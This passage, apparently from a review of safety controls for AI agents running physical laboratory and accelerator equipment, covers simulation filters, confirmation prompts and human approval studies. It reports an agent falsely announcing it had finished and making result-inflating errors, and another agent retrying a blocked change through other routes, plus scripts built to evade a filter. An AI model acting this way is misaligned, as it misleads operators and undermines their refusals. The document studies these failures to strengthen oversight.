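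The operator had to step in repeatedly. The agent kept tuning two settings after they had stopped helping, announced several times that it had finished when it had not, and made fitting errors that would have exaggerated the result. Wang and colleagues later asked the model most of the same questions separately, and it answered them correctly. The gate could not have caught any of these mistakes, because a script that tunes the wrong setting can stay within every limit.

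Wang and colleagues tested the filter at the University of Maryland, on the live control hardware of a different ion-trap experiment but without signals from trapped ions. They used 1,932 scripts, written by a language model or by hand, and ran about 250 further tests of the filter's internal workings. The filter approved all 631 scripts that were realistic calibrations. It blocked every intended action that exceeded a configured limit, whether the script set the value directly, expressed it in the hardware's own units or built it up in a loop. It also approved some scripts written to evade its checks, so Wang and colleagues claim that it protects against an agent's mistakes but not against a determined attacker.

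The 631 approvals are encouraging mainly as evidence that the filter is convenient to use. Operators would soon look for ways around a filter that refused one calibration in ten. This one seems unlikely to cause that problem, although 631 approvals cannot rule out a small rate of false refusals. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the filter having no probabilistic part. That explains why the same script always gets the same verdict, but a fixed rule with too tight a limit would consistently refuse good scripts. The result therefore owes as much to well-chosen limits, which another laboratory would have to work out for itself.

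The tests also provide little evidence about ordinary use. They used scripts prepared for the occasion, and Wang and colleagues have not yet run the system unattended for a long period, though they plan to.

### What a clean trace does not promise

A trace shows what the controls would do, but not how the ions, the beam or the sample would respond. Wang and colleagues chose this narrow scope so that they could state exactly what the filter guarantees. In an ion trap, the limitation is usually tolerable. If a script shines the laser at a permitted but useless frequency, the data are empty and the agent tries again. The limitation matters more in an accelerator, where a simulator that models only the controls would approve a permitted magnet setting that loses the beam.

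Scripts that react to measurements raise a different problem, because the photon counter in dax.sim always returns zero. If a script does one thing when the ion is dark and another when it is bright, the trace covers only the dark case. Testing every path quickly becomes impossible, since a script with 20 yes-or-no measurements has about a million, and a loop that repeats until a measurement succeeds has no fixed number. The filter's check is therefore valid only for scripts whose operations do not depend on what they measure, and the syntax screen rejects scripts where it detects such a dependence. The agent can still adapt between scripts by reading the results of one before writing the next, which also goes through the gate, but it cannot safely write code that reacts to measurements within microseconds.

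Limits that apply during the run do not have this problem, because they act on whichever path the program takes. *PACE-SIMS* (2026) describes an agent for an instrument that analyses surfaces by firing ions at them. The agent turns a measurement plan into a fixed sequence of steps with safety limits. A researcher reviews the plan and then the executable version, and the program enforces the limits while it runs. But the agent writes the limits, so if it misunderstands the instrument, the same misunderstanding can affect both the commands and the limits, and only the researcher's review could catch the error. At Duke, the operator writes the limits. A slower instrument could enforce the operator's limits during the run.

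The simulated devices can also differ from the real ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that dax.sim does not yet reproduce some advanced driver features, so the trace may be wrong when a command uses them. A facility can reduce this risk by forbidding the agent from using features that the simulator does not model, but the agent can then do less.

Finally, an approval can remain valid after the limit it was based on changes. The filter stores a fingerprint of each approved script, and if the agent submits an identical copy, the filter issues a new token without simulating the script again. Stored approvals never expire. If an operator lowers a voltage limit from 10 V to 5 V, a script that the filter approved last week at 8 V can still run until the operator cancels its entry by hand. The filter does not detect that the limit has changed or identify the affected scripts.

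Wang and colleagues chose not to re-simulate every stored script after each change to the limits because it would take too much time during routine tuning. A quicker remedy would be to store the version of the limits with the fingerprint. A script would then need a new simulation only if the agent resubmitted it after a change, and judging by Riesebos and Brown's timings, that simulation would usually take less time than the run itself. This would avoid relying on an operator to remember a manual step, which is a weak safeguard on a busy day.

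### When the machine changes after the check

Even an accurate simulation, like a limits check, can be out of date by the time the command runs. If a colleague slides a detector into a motor's path while a tested move is waiting for approval, the motor will hit the detector even though the simulation was correct when it ran.

Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined it in language-model agents, using 66 office tasks such as managing messages, bookings and payments. In 56 of them, one tool call read something and a later call assumed it had not changed. This pattern can cause an error only if the information changes between the two calls, but the count suggests that agents produce it routinely.

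The most effective remedy tested was to combine the reading and acting calls into one tool, which removed the model's processing step between them. In tests with a messaging program, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds. Automatic detection found at most a quarter of the vulnerable sequences. A combined tool suits a simple change to a magnet, where it could read the current, add the step and write the result at once. It helps little if a person must approve the action in between, because saving 1.6 seconds hardly matters when the approval takes ten minutes.

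The tokens at Duke guarantee that the script that runs is the one the filter checked, but the apparatus may have changed state since the check. The simulator, dax.sim, treats each device's value as unknown until a script sets it, so a simulation does not start from the apparatus's actual state. Two scripts can therefore each pass the review even when the settings left by one make it a bad idea to run the other.

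*Safe-SDL* (Zhang, Que and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller procedure for automated chemistry, biology and materials laboratories. It borrows the idea of a transaction from databases, where a group of changes either takes effect completely or not at all. The software locks the equipment involved so that no other process can change it, and records the current state. It then simulates the whole path from that state to the target, since a reactor may overheat on the way to a safe final temperature. If the simulated path stays within the limits, the software runs the command, aborting it if the sensor readings differ too much from the prediction. Finally, it checks that the equipment has reached the intended state.

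A lock works only on programs written to obey it, and someone can bypass it by moving a motor by hand, as at the APS. It also doesn't prevent drift, such as a beam that moves as the tunnel warms. A second check immediately before the command runs is therefore useful, as is monitoring while it runs. A facility could also make an approval depend on the expected readings. For example, permission to set a magnet to 1.7 A could hold only while its current remained within 0.05 A of the 1.2 A the operator saw.

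### Digital twins in automated laboratories

A simulator that follows the current state of real equipment is usually called a digital twin. Google's VERID system keeps one for a laboratory robot that moves liquids between containers. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes three trials with dyes and water. The twin tracks the position of every plate, the liquid in every well and the supply of pipette tips. Before a script of commands can run, the software tests it on a copy of the twin. It checks the script again against the live twin when the agent sends it to the robot. In supervised runs, the operator's approval applies only to the script that passed the check.

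In one trial, the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough together. The tips span 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long, so the simulator refused the move. The agent switched to seven tips, which fit. Those seven tips came out of the trough coated with concentrated dye, and each later added about 40 per cent too much to its sample. The eighth tip, which had stayed dry, seemed to be delivering too little. The simulator did not model liquid clinging to plastic, so it could not detect the error introduced by switching to seven tips. The agent eventually found the cause by leaving a different tip dry and seeing the apparent fault move to that tip.

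Another trial went wrong in a similar way. The agent was supposed to halve the concentration of a dye at each step, but heavy dye settled at the bottom of the wells, and the pipette carried about 70 per cent of it forward instead of half. The twin's volumes were all correct. Delley and colleagues' twin tracks objects and volumes accurately but does not calculate how liquids flow, so it is better suited to preventing collisions and overflows than bad measurements.

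In chemistry, a simulation needs to model the reaction as well as the controls. *Safe-SDL* includes a case in which an agent proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike of 300°C, the software refuses the command, and the agent proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. A simulator of the controls alone would have shown only a valve opening. The paper's argument is based mostly on theory and the designs of existing systems, including Osprey, so the case illustrates how the procedure is meant to work but doesn't show how often it would succeed.

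### When a simulator is good enough

The harm a facility wants to prevent determines what its simulator must model. A model of the control electronics may be enough to catch an excessive voltage. To predict a collision, the simulator needs the shapes and positions of the equipment, and to predict a lost beam, it needs the motion of the electrons. Many facilities can meet one of these needs without meeting the others, so it makes little sense to call a simulator good enough in general.

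The facility also needs to know how wrong the simulator can be. *Safe-SDL* sets the demanding standard that safe behaviour in simulation must guarantee safe behaviour in reality, and it calls for documented accuracy bounds that determine the safety margin. If a reactor must not exceed 200°C and past predictions have been up to 20°C too low, the software should refuse any command that takes the simulated temperature above 180°C (these numbers are invented). Past comparisons between simulation and reality apply only to similar conditions. An agent exploring a new reaction or beam configuration is likely to leave those conditions, and there a prediction would be most useful but hardest to trust. *Safe-SDL* recommends conservative limits in such cases until experiments supply better data.

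The simulation must also start from the right state. *EnvTrace* (2025), a method for judging beamline code by the channel changes it produces in a simulator, first loads the instrument's latest archived settings. At the LCLS X-ray laser, operators can start a digital twin from live or archived readings and try changes to magnet strengths or radio-frequency settings before applying them, according to *Expanding LUME to Support Virtual Accelerators and Digital Twins* (2026). LCLS also uses a virtual accelerator every night to test the software that Badger, an optimisation program, uses to operate the real machine. This kind of test can reveal broken software even if the beam model is rough, so it is a reasonable first use for a simulator whose accuracy nobody has measured.

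Building such models is becoming easier. In *Closing the Loop*, Brynes, King and colleagues (2026) generate a virtual control system that mirrors an accelerator's hardware and connect it to a simulation of the beam. They have tested the method for CLARA, an electron accelerator in England, for the injector of the ISIS neutron source, and for a proposed British X-ray laser. The X-ray laser has not been built, so nobody can check its model against the real machine, and the fact that the model runs does not show that it is accurate.

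Before using an accelerator's twin as a gate, a facility would have to make that comparison with the kinds of command its agent will send. Staff could replay a few months of archived changes in the twin and count the cases in which it predicted a stable beam but the real beam was lost. Beam losses are rare, so a few months may contain too few to give a reliable rate, and the archive will include few of the unusual settings an agent might try. Until the facility has such a count, operators can treat a simulated run that shows no problems as useful advice, but they should still examine the command themselves.

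## What a confirmation step asks of the operator

When nobody knows how accurate a simulation is, an operator has to decide whether a command should run. A confirmation step holds the command until the operator answers. Notification, supervision and later review also involve a person and are easy to mistake for confirmation, but they let the command go ahead.

Lightfall has all four. In the May 2026 scan over two detector axes, the agent posted a summary of the detector, the axes and the default settings only after starting the scan, so the summary was a notification. The operator could supervise the scan using on-screen buttons to pause, stop or abort it, but it would continue unless someone intervened. The logbook kept every tool call for later review, which can reveal a mistake but not prevent it.

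Pandolfi and colleagues require confirmation for only a few actions. A yes/no prompt appears in the chat before the agent moves a motor further than a set distance or makes a destructive change to a plan, such as aborting and resetting it.

If the operator is away, a confirmation step keeps the motor where it is, which is one way to distinguish it from other safeguards. A message reading "moving in ten seconds unless you cancel" is supervision rather than confirmation, because the motor moves if nobody reads it.

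A facility also has to make sure some program provides the confirmation step. BAIT MCP, the tool server at the APS, deliberately omits it. Du and colleagues argue that approval belongs in the agent program, where the operator is working and one policy can cover every tool server. If a facility connects an agent program that lacks a confirmation mode, BAIT MCP will move hardware without review. A facility therefore needs to test the confirmation prompts whenever it changes its agent program.

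### Plans, scripts, single writes and standing approvals

Hellert distinguishes between confirming a plan, confirming code and confirming a single write. An operator can also give a standing approval, which approves a whole class of actions in advance.

| What the operator approves | What the operator can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | The steps, their order and what each passes to the next | The code and most of the values, which do not exist yet |
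| A script | Every line of the code | Values that the script computes or reads as it runs |
| A single write | The channel and the new value | The rest of the sequence, and often the present value |
| A class of actions | A description of the class, perhaps with a maximum number of uses | Each individual action |

Approving a plan is a good way to catch a misunderstood request. If the agent in the ALS hysteresis measurement had planned to record the beam size at the wrong beamline, the operator could have noticed before the agent wrote any code. But the operator approves the plan before seeing any setpoints, so Osprey's *Human Approval*, a guide to the framework's earlier version, shows how to add a second approval step after the code is written.

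At that second stop, the operator receives the code along with a safety level and a list of concerns. In the guide's sample programs, the safety level indicates whether the software has found a write to the machine anywhere in the script, but not how dangerous the write is. A script that changes a corrector by 0.01 A therefore gets the same level as one that switches off the corrector's power supply. One sample rates such scripts "medium" and another rates them "high".

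For single writes, the guide's prompt lists each write's channel and value and adds a sentence about the purpose, such as "Set beam current to target value". The software copies the channels and values from the pending writes, so the model cannot misstate them. The sentence about the purpose is less reliable if it comes from the model's plan.

The newer version of Osprey has a shorter prompt. In the sector 3 corrector example, the operator sees only "Write 1.7 A to SR03C:COR:H1:CURRENT?" The prompt omits the present current of 1.2 A, so the operator has to find it elsewhere to check the size of the step.

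The Duke ion-trap experiment shows why people want standing approvals. While the agent was adjusting the waveform against magnetic noise, every call to the generator needed a token from a person. Wang and colleagues allow tokens with a usage quota, which can spare the operator from answering each time. A quota limits the number of calls, but the facility must also decide what may change between them, because permission to send the same waveform ten times is much narrower than permission to send any ten waveforms.

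Software can withhold standing approvals where mistakes would do the most harm. The documentation for OpenClaw, an agent program, gives an example in which the agent installs a new version of a service. For test systems, the person may choose "allow once", "allow always" or "deny". For the live system, the person can only choose "allow once" or "deny". A facility could likewise accept standing approvals for a simulated instrument but not for the real one.

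### A scan of 200 points

Suppose an agent scans a sample at 200 points, and each point needs three writes: two motor positions and an exposure time. If the operator must confirm every write, the scan produces 600 prompts. At ten seconds per prompt, the operator spends 100 minutes answering them, in addition to the measurement time.

The operator can approve the plan in one prompt. If the points form a regular grid, that approval can cover every value, because the corners and spacing determine all 200 positions. The operator can check those few numbers properly, but could hardly do the same for 600 separate ones.

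An adaptive scan is harder to approve in advance. In the Lightfall scan, the default was to measure ten scattered points and then use a statistical model to choose each new position from the results so far. If the 200-point scan worked the same way, 380 of its 400 motor positions would not yet have been chosen when the operator approved the plan. The operator would in effect be approving a region, such as 0 to 5 on each axis, and a maximum number of points. To do this responsibly, they need to know whether any position in the region, or any path between two positions, could cause a collision, rather than whether one particular move is right. Someone who knows the equipment can often determine this before the scan begins.

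As a compromise, the operator could approve ten points at a time, which takes 20 prompts. But the statistical model would then have to choose all ten together, so it could not use the first nine results to choose the tenth. The scan would probably need more points to give as much information.

Lightfall's distance threshold also reduces the number of prompts, but distance is only a rough guide to danger. With a threshold of 5 mm, an agent could move a motor 24 mm in six 4 mm steps without a prompt. A 1 mm move beside a detector may also be riskier than a 20 mm move in open space. The threshold would probably not apply to the moves in the May scan, because the prompt comes before the agent's own tool calls and a separate program, Tsuchinoko, chose the positions.

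### Whether approval amounts to control

In their status paper on Osprey, Hellert and colleagues write that no command touches the machine without an operator's explicit consent. It is tempting to conclude that if a person approves every write, a person controls the machine. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The operator sees the real action rather than only the model's summary of it.
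2. The operator can judge whether the action is right.
3. The operator does judge it.
4. The operator is free to refuse.
5. What runs is what the operator approved.

Whether operators actually judge what they approve has to be measured. The other four premises depend on how the system works and on the circumstances, and any of them can fail even if the operator is careful.

### Seeing the real action in a long script

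An operator can read every line of a long script and still miss what it will do. In the ALS measurement, the script that moved the insertion devices used gaps that an earlier script had found. If it loaded those gaps from a results file, the numbers would not appear in the code. The operator could confirm that the script moves each device from its largest gap to its smallest without knowing how small the smallest gap is. If a faulty archive reading had made that gap far too small, the code would still look correct.

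Osprey screens code for risky patterns before the operator sees it. This catches the obvious cases, but it would miss a wrong number in a results file because that number isn't in the code. A simulated trace like the one at Duke would show the actual setpoints, but it could run to hundreds of lines, so the operator might again have to rely on a summary. If ordinary software calculated that summary from the trace, such as the lowest and highest value for each channel, it would at least not depend on the model's description of its own script.

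A confirmation prompt can also hide the real action by repeating the operator's name for a device. In the "LL Z" mix-up in Lightfall, the agent chose the wrong device, LS_LLHTA. A prompt to move "LL Z" by 2 mm would have looked right to the scientist, who had used that name in the request. A prompt that named LS_LLHTA would have given the scientist a chance to notice the error, provided they knew what that device was.

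### Judging an action without machine training

Visiting users often know a great deal about their samples and little about the machine. Their ability to judge an action depends partly on how the software presents it. Du and colleagues describe a session at an X-ray microscope in which a user asked for a fine scan around the centre of an interface, a boundary visible in earlier images. The agent fitted a line to the boundary and requested a scan centred at x = 1000 and y = −2624. The user would probably recognise the right place on the image at once, but not easily from two coordinates. In this case, a prompt that marked the place on the image would solve the problem.

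A better display would not help as much with the accelerator. Du and colleagues expect that beamline users might one day adjust selected accelerator settings themselves, for instance to make a local orbit bump, which is a small, deliberate shift in the electron beam's path. A visiting biologist could see whether the X-rays on the sample had improved, but not whether the bump had disturbed a neighbouring beamline or brought the beam too close to the wall of its pipe. If the biologist approved the change, the log would show a person's consent even though nobody qualified had examined the action.

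The facility could send such requests to someone other than the person running the session. At a beamline, this might be a staff scientist or the control room. In the version Anthropic describes for Claude Code, a hook blocks the action until it finds the approver's recorded consent. At night, getting approval could mean a phone call or a long wait, so the facility would be under pressure to let the visitor decide.

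One sample rule in the Osprey approval guide requires less approval from operators during working hours and full approval from everyone else at any time. This is sensible if somebody qualified answers the extra prompts, but if a visiting user answers them, the person least able to judge the right answers gets the most prompts.

### Refusing during a fault

An operator who is recovering from a fault may understand a proposed action and still find it hard to refuse. In their first paper on the framework, Hellert and colleagues give fault recovery as an example of work done under tight time constraints. Suppose the beam has been lost, more than 40 beamlines are waiting, and the agent proposes new settings for a group of magnets. The operator has doubts but no proof that the settings are wrong. If they have practised the manual procedure, they can refuse the proposal and restore the beam themselves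 in some extra minutes. But if they have come to depend on the agent, refusing may leave them with no other way to restore the beam, and they will have to explain the delay.

After an operator refuses a tool call, the agent may try to make the same change another way. In a Lightfall session, a hook blocked the agent's attempt to rename a label. The agent then tried to overwrite the whole panel, and after that to run code directly. Lightfall blocked both attempts, and the agent stopped to ask the user how to proceed. The change was trivial, but if each block had been a confirmation prompt, the user would have had to refuse the same change three times. During a fault, repeated requests could wear down an operator who was right to refuse the first one.

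The software also needs a rule for prompts that nobody answers. If the user does not respond to an outside agent's connection request, Lightfall rejects it after a short time. Treating silence as refusal works well before an operation begins, but halfway through a recovery it might leave some magnets at their new settings and others at their old ones. A recovery procedure should therefore prompt the operator only at points where it can safely stop.

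### Running exactly what the operator approved

A language model may write a different script each time it receives the same request. An agent that regenerated its code after approval could run something the operator had never seen. The earlier version of Osprey avoids this by storing the code with the approval request and running the stored copy. The automatically issued tokens at Duke give the same protection.

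These protections apply only to commands that go through the approval step. Wang and colleagues report that when the control system scans its collection of scripts, it can run a file that the agent has written but nobody has reviewed. They left this route open to keep the agent efficient but plan to close it. They also kept another way around the filter during the initial deployment. An operator who knew only about the prompts would overestimate how much control the prompts provide.

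A script's effect can also change even if its text doesn't. In the ALS example, suppose the operator approves the script that moves the insertion devices, and then the script that finds the gaps runs again and replaces the results file. The approved script would then move the devices to different gaps. To prevent this, an approval has to cover the files a script reads as well as the script itself.

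Du and colleagues propose tying each approval to a specific target, a specific change and the conditions under which it remains valid, and rechecking the approval just before execution. They add that an agent must not treat its memory of an earlier approval as permission for a later action. If an operator agreed on Monday to open a shutter, the agent may record this, but it needs new permission to open it on Tuesday.

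An operator who edits a proposed action in Osprey can introduce an error that any earlier check would have missed, because that check ran on the unedited version. For example, the operator might type 17 A instead of 1.7 A. The limits check that Osprey runs after approval is therefore necessary even when the operator is an expert.

### The case for asking about everything

A facility that requires approval for every action does not have to predict which ones are dangerous. Any rule for skipping prompts depends on sorting actions in advance, and the sorting can be wrong. Osprey's earlier search for writes in scripts could miss ordinary forms of the command, so a facility that required approval only for scripts with detected writes would have run the missed ones without approval. Under one approval setting in the newer version, the model determines whether approval is needed. An error about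 a magnet's role could then lead it both to propose a harmful change and to skip the approval request. Frequent prompts are also useful when a system is new, because staff can count how often operators edit or reject its proposals.

More prompts don't necessarily give the operator more information. An operator who receives one prompt to move a detector into the beam path and another, a few minutes later, to open the shutter may approve both. The same operator would be more likely to notice the danger in a plan that listed the two steps one after the other. On a busy shift, operators may also stop following a rule that requires constant attention. In the earlier version of Osprey, users could change the approval setting mid-session with a short command, and an operator facing 600 prompts would have a strong reason to do so.

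### The case for asking rarely

The opposite view is that a person's attention is scarce, so the system should ask for it only on decisions that software cannot make. The Duke filter follows this approach by referring a script to the operator when it cannot reach a verdict. *Tool Approval*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI models, describes a general form of this arrangement, in which an automatic approver can accept a tool call, reject it or pass it to another approver, who may be a person. The operator then receives fewer prompts, each about something the software could not settle.

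The number of prompts depends on how the facility words its rule. Du and colleagues recommend a confirmation mode for actions that may affect data on the host computer, change the state of the instrument or cannot be undone. Taken literally, this covers every motor move, so the 200-point scan would again produce 600 prompts unless the agent ran it as a single tool call. Elsewhere they recommend confirmation for "consequential or irreversible" instrument actions. This wording is narrower, but the facility must still decide which actions are consequential. Deciding which are reversible is also harder than it may seem.

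The strongest objection to asking rarely is that when an action is wrongly sorted as needing no confirmation, it runs without a prompt and the mistake is hard to notice. Unnecessary prompts are easier to detect because they annoy operators, who may complain. Operators who are seldom asked may also have lost track of the experiment by the time a prompt appears. If the first prompt comes 150 points into a scan and is about whether to abort and reset, the operator has to work out what the agent has been doing before deciding. Pandolfi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a tested policy for when their agent may act unattended and when it should ask. They are testing its behaviour around large motor moves and destructive plan changes, and they intend to test confirmation policies against adversarial prompts as well as cooperative use.

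Asking the operator to confirm once seems better for a scan that staff have already tested and that stays within fixed limits. The operator can examine the region or procedure carefully, and further prompts would add little. Each direct write to an accelerator should require its own confirmation, at least while such writes are few, because a single wrong setting can affect every beamline. This would add few interruptions at the APS, where most of the agent's accelerator work is read-only.

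## How often people approve what they have not checked

A confirmation step protects a machine only if the operator judges the proposed action before approving it. The approval rate in a facility's logs is a poor measure of whether operators do this. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 writes, ten of them wrong. An operator who refuses exactly those ten has the same 99 per cent approval rate as one who approves all ten and refuses ten harmless writes because the channel names look unfamiliar.

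A better measure is the share of wrong proposals that people approve, which is zero for the first operator and 100 per cent for the second. The facility also needs to know the share of correct proposals that people refuse, because an operator who refused everything would never approve a mistake but would also block every useful change.

To calculate either share, someone has to know which proposals were wrong, but in ordinary work nobody counts the mistakes that go unnoticed. Researchers therefore plant errors. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues had 31 novices follow an emergency procedure in a simulated nuclear control room. An automated aid gave a verdict at each of 45 steps, six of them wrong, and the participants had to approve or reject each verdict. Researchers can then count the wrong verdicts that people accept separately from the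 correct ones they reject.

### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or to assume nothing is wrong when there is no alert, without checking other information. It leads to two kinds of error, which Stein (2026) defines for nuclear safety reviewers in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*. An error of commission is following wrong automated advice despite contrary evidence, and an error of omission is failing to act because the automation raised no alert.

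An operator can make one kind of error by approving a write to the wrong magnet. Another kind is missing a problem because the agent did not report it. This can happen without any prompt, so a confirmation step does not prevent it. For example, if an agent with read-only access searches the archive for faulty beam monitors and lists only three of four, staff may never look for the fourth.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) summarises research that measured two kinds of error in a cockpit task. When the computer prompted participants to do something wrong, they did it 65 per cent of the time, even though the flight instruments contradicted the prompt. When the computer failed to flag an event that the gauges clearly showed, they missed it 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for people working without the computer.

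Experience can also affect the two errors differently. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some of them saw the aid miss faults during training, while the others were only told that it might. Those who had seen it miss faults later made fewer errors of omission, but they followed wrong diagnoses as readily as the others. A facility that has measured one kind of error therefore can't assume that the other is equally common.

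A facility cannot find out by asking its operators how often they approve changes they have not checked. Stein describes cockpit simulations in which pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, although they had said beforehand that they would not.

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions, most of them harmless. Unlike automation bias, which can affect how a person responds to the first prompt of the day, it builds up over time. Sending fewer prompts should therefore reduce fatigue but may not reduce automation bias.

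### One dangerous command among harmless ones

The experiment most like approving an agent's confirmation prompt comes from software development. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and reported the results in August 2026. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text was different.

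Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command, and the other 910 approved it. With a sample this large, chance would move the refusal rate by about two percentage points in either direction, so the main uncertainty is whether other people in other settings would behave similarly.

The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but it may not explain all of the drop. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

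Even if fatigue causes the whole decline, it explains the smaller part of the problem. About 83 per cent of testers approved the dangerous command early in a session, before they had much time to tire. A facility that cut its prompts from 600 to 20 would avoid the worst of the decline, but most of its operators might still approve a bad command.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated reviewer, a program that uses a language model to block risky actions. It blocked 937 (89.0 per cent). Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed six that testers refused. The remaining counts follow by subtraction.

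| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring every command to pass both the automated reviewer and a human tester would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, which is 0.6 percentage points more than the reviewer alone. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed. They would have refused about 16 if the two had failed independently. The number was lower most likely because some commands were hard for both to recognise as dangerous.

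This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with the reviewer in place. They would receive far fewer prompts, which might make them more attentive. They might also be less careful because software had already checked the command. The experiment does not show which effect would be stronger, because its testers worked without the reviewer.

Anthropic had an interest in a result that favoured the automated reviewer, as it did with its allow-rule figures. The test environment probably lowered the refusal rate too, because the testers had no projects of their own at risk and so had less reason to read each prompt than programmers working on their own files. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual.

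The refusal rate also reflects two different failures. Some testers presumably did not read the command, and others may have read it without understanding what it would do. An accelerator operator who knows the magnets should be less likely to misunderstand a command. But Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous, while a write to the corrector in sector 8 looks almost exactly like a write to the one in sector 3.

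### Approval rates in ordinary use

In ordinary use, people approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic engineering post, put the share at 93 per cent, and the August 2026 figure was 97 per cent. The rise could mean that users had become less careful, that the agent had improved, or that the mix of users and tasks had changed.

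A high approval rate is partly correct behaviour, because most commands in a coding session are harmless. If one command in a hundred deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent. The 97 per cent figure could therefore come from careful reading or from approving without reading, and only the planted commands in the experiment suggest that many of the approvals were given without reading.

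The approval rate also leaves out every action that no longer produces a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62 per cent of users have used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. Many others have written broad allow-rules. If a facility offered similar shortcuts, its approval rate would cover only the prompts that operators had not switched off.

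Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, thirteen times the rate at which they refuse single actions. They may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so this figure does not measure how many bad plans people catch. It does suggest that the same users can read and object when the question concerns their own goal and comes up only occasionally. This supports asking an operator to approve the plan of a scan, although the plan may not include the setpoints, where a mistake could go unnoticed.

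Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A language model graded each session for harmful actions and for whether the user had explicitly requested them. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4 per cent of sessions with the automated reviewer.

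This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and flagged sessions are not typical. Some of the harmful actions may also have gone through because of an old allow-rule rather than a fresh approval. Still, these sessions involved real projects, so an artificial setting can't fully explain the experiment's results.

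### Following a wrong diagnosis in a simulated control room

Facility operators are trained and usually have instruments that are independent of the agent. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave their participants both. They taught 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a valve leaked or jammed, or a sensor failed, the students had to identify the cause and order the right repair. Training and practice took four and a half hours, and everyone passed a test before continuing.

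Fourteen students worked without help. The others, in three groups of 14, used one of three aids:

1. The first aid diagnosed the fault.
2. The second also listed the actions to take.
3. The third diagnosed the fault, proposed the actions and carried them out once the student confirmed, much like an agent with a confirmation step.

The experimenters told all three groups that their aid was highly reliable but imperfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

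Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43 per cent) followed the wrong diagnosis. The numbers in the three groups were six, seven and five, which are too close to show that one aid was safer than another. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to diagnose. Most of the students who got it wrong with an aid would probably have got it right without one.

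Eleven of those 18 students had opened every reading they needed to tell that the aid's diagnosis was wrong. The experimenters knew this because the simulator displayed each reading only after a mouse click. The 11 students spent about as long on each reading as they did when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

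Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, looked into this more closely with 88 students and an aid that acts once the user confirms. The aid's final diagnosis was wrong. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students accepted it. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of these seemed to have taken in little of what they saw.

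*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes between people who follow a machine without consulting contrary evidence and people who follow it despite knowing of such evidence. The students who looked at the evidence but did not take it in fall between these two groups. A facility could easily miss this behavior, because its records would show that the operator had opened the right screens before approving.

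Reichenbach and colleagues also varied the students' earlier experience with the aid. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail followed the wrong diagnosis (about 20 per cent), compared with two of the 44 who had seen one failure (4.5 per cent). The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no clear difference. Six students followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and five did so after twenty.

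The difference in pace may explain why that last result seems to conflict with the decline in Anthropic's experiment. The simulated faults arrived about once every six minutes, while a coding agent can produce approval prompts in quick succession. Confirming a few magnet changes an hour is closer to the students' pace, while confirming every motor move in a scan is closer to the testers'.

The error rate also varies greatly between similar experiments. In earlier studies with the same type of simulator, between 20 and 75 per cent of participants followed the wrong diagnosis; the highest figure comes from the experiment by Bahner and colleagues. Details of training and procedure evidently affect the rate a great deal, so a facility would be unwise to assume that its own rate matches any one of these figures.

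The aids helped when they were right. Students with an aid diagnosed nearly 100 per cent of the ordinary faults correctly, compared with 91 per cent for those without. If at most 57 per cent of students get the diagnosis right when the aid is wrong, an aid that is correct more than about 79 per cent of the time improves the average. This estimate rests on a single planted error and small groups. It also counts all mistakes equally, which suits a simulator better than an accelerator, where the harm from one wrong write may outweigh the benefit of many correct ones.

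Letting an agent proceed unless the operator objects does not necessarily save effort compared with requiring explicit approval, at least when prompts are infrequent. Watkins and colleagues compared the two arrangements in another simulated nuclear procedure. Participants responded faster when the automation would proceed by default, but their workload was higher on some measures, possibly because they had to keep track of the time left to object. Their trust in the automation also varied widely from person to person.

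### When experts receive wrong advice

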